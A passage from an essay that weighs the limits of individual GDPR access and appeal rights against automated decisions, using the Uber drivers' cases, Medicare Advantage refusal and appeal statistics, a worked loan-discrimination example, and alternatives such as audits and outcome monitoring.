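The study concludes that the companies in the access cases would have had more grounds to refuse, because an employer could argue that a worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute and not to protect their data. This conclusion is convincing for the Uber drivers, who had openly said they wanted to prove they were employees. The district court rejected Uber's claim of abuse in 2021, but Uber would have had a much better argument under the Commission's wording. The governments' June draft would protect drivers better, because a company would have to demonstrate that a driver had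 acted in bad faith.

The study is less persuasive about the deactivated drivers. It argues that Uber could more easily have justified automated fraud detection as necessary for its contracts. But even when an automated decision is necessary, people still have a right to human intervention and a chance to comment, and Uber had not heard the drivers. Their right to an explanation also depended on whether the decision was automated, not on whether it was lawful. Uber would therefore probably still have lost on the drivers' right to information, though it might have had a stronger defence against the part of the 2026 fine imposed for the decisions themselves.

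The study's choice of cases limits what it can show. Workers or regulators had won all four, so the new rules could only leave the result unchanged or make it worse. A sample that included requests made in bad faith would have shown whether the changes also solve a real problem for companies. Ponce Del Castillo had already criticized the bill publicly in her July 2026 article *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*. The text has also changed, with the governments agreeing their own position in October, a few weeks before Turki reported on the study.

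The study predicts, among other things, that workers would have to make more specific requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help just to see information their employer already has. The Uber drivers' experience already gives this some support. In 2021 the district court told them to be more specific about the data they wanted, and they needed two more years and an appeal to get an explanation of systems whose workings only Uber knew.

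## How far individual rights reach

Access and challenge rights help only the people who use them. To use them, a person has to know that the rights exist, suspect that a decision is wrong, write to the controller, and persist if the answer is poor. The Uber and Ola drivers had a union, a specialist lawyer and a grant to help them do this, but most people have none of these.

### How many people use the rights

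The most detailed EU figures come from the European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 487a* (2019), a survey of about 27,000 people on six GDPR rights, published a year after the regulation began to apply. Of those surveyed, 65% had heard of the right of access and 18% said they had used it. For the right to correction, the figures were 61% and 16%. The right to have a say when decisions are automated was the least known of the six, at 41%, and 27% of respondents had heard of none of them.

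The 18% is probably too high for access requests in the legal sense, since it would mean tens of millions of people had made one. In the authorities' joint check, about three quarters of controllers reported ten or fewer requests in 2023. Some respondents may have counted looking up their details in an online account or using a large platform's download tool.

In a 2024 survey, 72% of respondents had heard of the GDPR and 40% understood what it meant, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2024). Controllers have to announce automated decisions in advance in their privacy notices, but only 37.6% of EU internet users say they read these notices before giving out data, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus lags EU average in online data protection habits* (2026).

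Far fewer people file a complaint. The EU's supervisory authorities receive over 100,000 complaints a year, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), or roughly one for every 4,500 residents. People may have little to complain about, may not know how to complain, or may have given up earlier. The figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody counts the decisions that people could have complained about.

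### Refusals that few people appeal

American health insurance gives a clearer picture, because some insurers must report how many requests they refuse and how many refusals people appeal. Medicare is the federal health insurance for older people and some disabled people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. These insurers require prior authorisation for many expensive treatments, meaning they must approve the treatment before the patient receives it.

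Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests (7.7%) in full or in part in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals (about 470,000), and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed (about 380,000). Nobody challenged the other 3.6 million or more.

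KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025. This figure covers fewer insurers than the earlier one and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't show that appeals have become less successful. The rate was 47% for insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% on the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

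Not all of these refusals are automated. The inspector general of the US health department traced wrongful refusals to several causes, including insurers' own medical criteria, demands for unnecessary documents, system errors, and mistakes in manual review (HHS OIG, 2022). Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the statistics don't separate refusals by software from refusals by staff, so they show how people respond to refusals in general. Patients also have help that loan applicants lack, because the doctor who ordered the treatment can appeal for them. If only one refusal in nine leads to an appeal even with that help, the share among refused borrowers could easily be lower.

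### What the successful appeals show

About four fifths of the appeals succeeded, but the share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong may be different, because people with a strong case, or a doctor willing to argue it, are more likely to appeal. Some appeals succeed because they supply a document that the first request lacked. An insurer may also reverse a refusal to avoid the next stage. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a defeat there hurts the plan's public quality rating.

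The inspector general's figures for care after a hospital stay, which KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings together, show how much the pattern varies:

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
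| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Appeals over skilled nursing were the rarest and succeeded most often. Perhaps only patients with excellent cases appealed, or perhaps insurers' decisions in these cases were unusually bad. Comparing insurers doesn't show which explanation is right, because the pattern reverses across insurers. Kaiser Permanente had the smallest share of appeals in 2024 (1.6%) and also the lowest success rate (51.0%), though unlike its competitors it runs its own hospitals.

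A random sample of refusals avoids this problem because it includes people who did not challenge them. The inspector general drew one from one week in June 2019, and reviewers checked the files. Of 247 refused prior authorisation requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*.

Combining this with the 2019 appeal rate gives a rough estimate of how many people with valid requests did not appeal. Out of every 100 requests refused that year, people appealed 7.5, and 13 met the rules. If every appeal concerned one of those 13, then 5.5 valid requests went unchallenged. If no appeal did, all 13 went unchallenged. So between 6% and 14% of the people who did not appeal (5.5 to 13 out of 92.5) had valid requests. At the same rates, roughly 200,000 to 500,000 refusals of valid requests would have gone unchallenged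 in 2024.

The estimate comes from a small sample and leaves out people who could have won by sending in a missing document. But it puts the error rate among people who didn't appeal far below 80%, and it still implies that hundreds of thousands of people got no help from the right to appeal.

### Does individual control scale?

Daniel Solove, an American law professor, argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people can't manage their own privacy because too many organisations hold data about them. He added that harm often comes from combining data from several places, which people can't foresee when they deal with each organisation separately. *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023) extended the criticism to rights such as access and correction. Someone who spent one hour a year checking the data held by each of 200 organisations would need five 40-hour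 weeks a year.

Solove's objection is much stronger against routine checking than against contesting a known decision. The refused loan applicant doesn't have to check all 200 companies, because she knows which one turned her down and can write to it.

Even one access request can lead to a long correspondence. According to its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), the campaign group noyb got satisfactory replies to only 16.5% of the access requests it sent over eight years. noyb probably focuses on companies it already suspects of breaking the rules, so other people may get better results.

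The reply also fails when people never learn that anything happened. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes a 2018 complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union that Facebook's tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. The group struggled to find people who could complain because, as its lawyer put it, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

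Edwards and Veale's "transparency fallacy" objection is that a right to explanations can distract from remedies that work better. The GDPR contains both, but attention and money are limited, and the Commission's 2024 report gives some evidence that individual complaints displace other work. Data protection authorities have to handle every complaint, and several told the Commission that complaints, most of which they considered trivial and unfounded, left them too few resources for their own investigations. The authorities have an interest in saying so, since they want larger budgets. The Commission answered that they are free to set priorities, and that many already group similar complaints or settle them amicably.

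Another objection is that people can't judge what they can't understand. Müller (2025) points out in *Deep opacity in AI* that a system can be opaque to some people and not others. The lender's formula is opaque only to the applicant, because the lender could explain it. Even the experts who built many machine-learning models can't explain a result, and Müller argues that in some cases no amount of effort would change this. He concludes that people often can't make the judgements that data protection law expects of them. This is a serious problem for anyone disputing how a model weighs the evidence, but it matters less to someone checking a payment history against her bank statements, because she doesn't need to understand the model.

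### Why one file can't reveal discrimination

Some unfair decisions can't be detected from any one person's data. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank customer who is refused a loan by software. Even with a full explanation of her own case, she can't tell whether the software refuses a larger share of women than of men.

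The lender's formula can show how this happens. Take applicants with an income of 20 thousand and no missed payments:

z = −1.0 + 0.8 − 0 + 0.1 × years at address

This reaches 0, the point at which the lender approves a loan, after two years at the same address. Now suppose that 100 such people from each of two ethnic groups apply, and that people in group B have moved more recently:

| | Group A | Group B |
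|---|---|---|
| Two years or more at their address: approved | 80 | 50 |
| Under two years: refused | 20 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |

A refused applicant with one year at her address scores 0.48, whichever group she belongs to. Her access request returns accurate data, so she has nothing to correct. The lender truthfully tells her that one more year at the address would have been enough for approval, and it would give a refused applicant from the other group the same reply. Only someone who can compare the groups can see the 30-point gap between them.

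European law calls this indirect discrimination if a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without an objective justification. The person complaining must first show the disparity. The lender could then argue that time at an address predicts repayment, and a court would have to decide whether that justifies the harm. The lender may not have noticed the disparity. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, so many organisations lack the information to check.

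### What individual rights are still for

Defenders of individual rights accept much of this, but they don't judge the rights only by how many errors people find. Margot Kaminski's *Binary Governance* (2019) distinguishes three reasons for regulating automated decisions. The first is dignity, which requires an organisation to treat people as more than a set of data points. The second is justification, meaning the organisation should have acceptable reasons for its decision. The third is preventing harm such as error and bias.

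A right to an explanation and a hearing serves a person's dignity even if the decision to refuse her was correct. If an audit of a million decisions showed that a lender was accurate and fair on average, the lender would still owe a refused applicant an answer about her own loan. Critics can fairly say that the right protects few people's dignity if few people use it, and that a form letter does little to protect anyone's.

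The other defence is that individuals supply regulators with evidence. The complaint by 171 French drivers led the Dutch authority to investigate and fine Uber. In the American insurance data, patients' appeals drew attention to skilled nursing. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concluded from the 95% reversal rate that insurers had refused some patients necessary care, and that the refusals nobody appealed were also a concern.

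Kaminski argues that neither individual rights nor duties on organisations can address all three concerns alone, so she proposes combining them. Her argument is convincing on the two cases in the lender example, because only the applicant could expose the false missed payment, while exposing the gap between the groups required a comparison across applicants. She leaves open how to divide a limited enforcement budget between rights and duties, and Edwards and Veale's warning still applies there.

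### Complaints by associations

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. Noyb brought the complaint about ChatGPT's false murder story in this way. Such an organisation can spread the cost of a legal argument over many cases and pursue it for years.

There is good evidence that this leads to enforcement. PPC Land's *GDPR report* credits noyb's efforts with more than €2 billion of the roughly €4.2 billion in fines that authorities had imposed by mid-2024. However, the authorities carried out the investigations, and companies often contest large fines in court.

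To bring a case, an association normally needs a person with a grievance, as well as facts, which usually come from that person's access request. Article 80 of the GDPR also lets countries allow associations to act without anyone's authorisation, but the European Commission says few have done so. A 2020 directive on representative actions partly makes up for this by letting approved consumer organisations sue over GDPR breaches. The people affected by the Facebook advertisements didn't know it, so an action without a named victim would have been more useful.

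### Pooled requests

People who pool their access requests, as the drivers did, can make comparisons that a single file doesn't allow, but they need a large enough pool to distinguish a real difference from chance. With ten applicants from each group in the lender example, the expected result is eight approvals in one group and five in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100 from each, a difference of 80 to 50 would almost never arise by chance.

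Who joins the pool matters even more. Refused applicants have the most reason to take part, but a pool of only refused applicants would show an approval rate of zero in both groups, so the organisers would also have to recruit people who got loans. One advantage of a pool over the lender's own records is that members can choose to state their ethnic origin.

Pooling depends entirely on the right of access and on receiving the data in a form that software can read. It is also the use of the right most exposed to the Commission's proposed abuse clause. Companies complain about the workload, but CADE's *NOYB analysis finds most data access requests under GDPR not properly handled* mentions survey data in which most data protection officers, who oversee compliance inside organisations, did not consider access requests a significant burden.

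### Impact assessments

An impact assessment shifts the work to the controller. The GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, and it presumes a high risk for fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that the controller must also consider discrimination. In the example, the lender could have found the gap before refusing anyone by running its formula on past applications, if it knew or could estimate each applicant's group.

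It is hard to tell how often assessments change a system, because the GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish them. Another weakness is that companies assess themselves. Katyal proposes codes of conduct and similar impact statements, but she also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, since employees can reveal what trade secrecy hides. Her example is Christopher Wylie, who disclosed that Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising.

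The GDPR asks controllers to seek the views of the people affected, where appropriate, when they carry out a data protection impact assessment. When people later exercise their individual rights, their complaints and corrections show which risks the assessment missed. If thirty loan applicants had errors from the same credit agency removed from their files, the lender would have a reason to reassess that agency's data.

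### Outside audits

Auditors don't need to wait for anyone to complain. The inspector general's audit of a random sample found valid requests among people who had never appealed. Some audits need no cooperation from the company. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes one in which researchers simulated male and female internet users, and Google more often showed the simulated men advertisements for a coaching service that promised high salaries. The researchers couldn't establish why.

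Another audit examined COMPAS, software that some American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. No defendant could have discovered this from their own score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' reoffending rates differ, so an audit also needs an agreed standard of fairness.

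Requiring audits by law doesn't guarantee that they happen. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of an independent bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports for 18. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their tools fall under it.

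Zuiderveen Borgesius wants regulators to have the powers, money and technical staff to examine systems in use, since reading the code often reveals little. Auditors with such powers could work without access requests from individuals. Other auditors depend on public records, as the journalists did, or on data that people have obtained and chosen to share.

### Duties to monitor outcomes

An audit covers one period, while a duty to monitor outcomes requires an organisation to keep tracking them. A lender, for example, might have to report each year how many people it refused in each group, how many objected and how many refusals it reversed.

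In the inspector general's report, detailed records showed that insurers and their contractors refused skilled nursing to 40% of the nursing home residents who requested it, compared with 11% of other patients. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them. When patients appealed its refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them.

Routine reporting doesn't yet show patterns like these, because insurers submit totals without separating types of care. The federal agency that runs Medicare began a pilot to collect more detailed data this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. KFF adds that the percentages insurers now publish are hard to interpret without the number of requests. An insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected them all or received none.

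The most informative figure in monitoring is the reversal rate, which means little if hardly anyone appeals. Monitoring also relies on accurate files. The lender's statistics would wrongly show that the refused applicant had missed a payment, and nothing in her row would look unusual.
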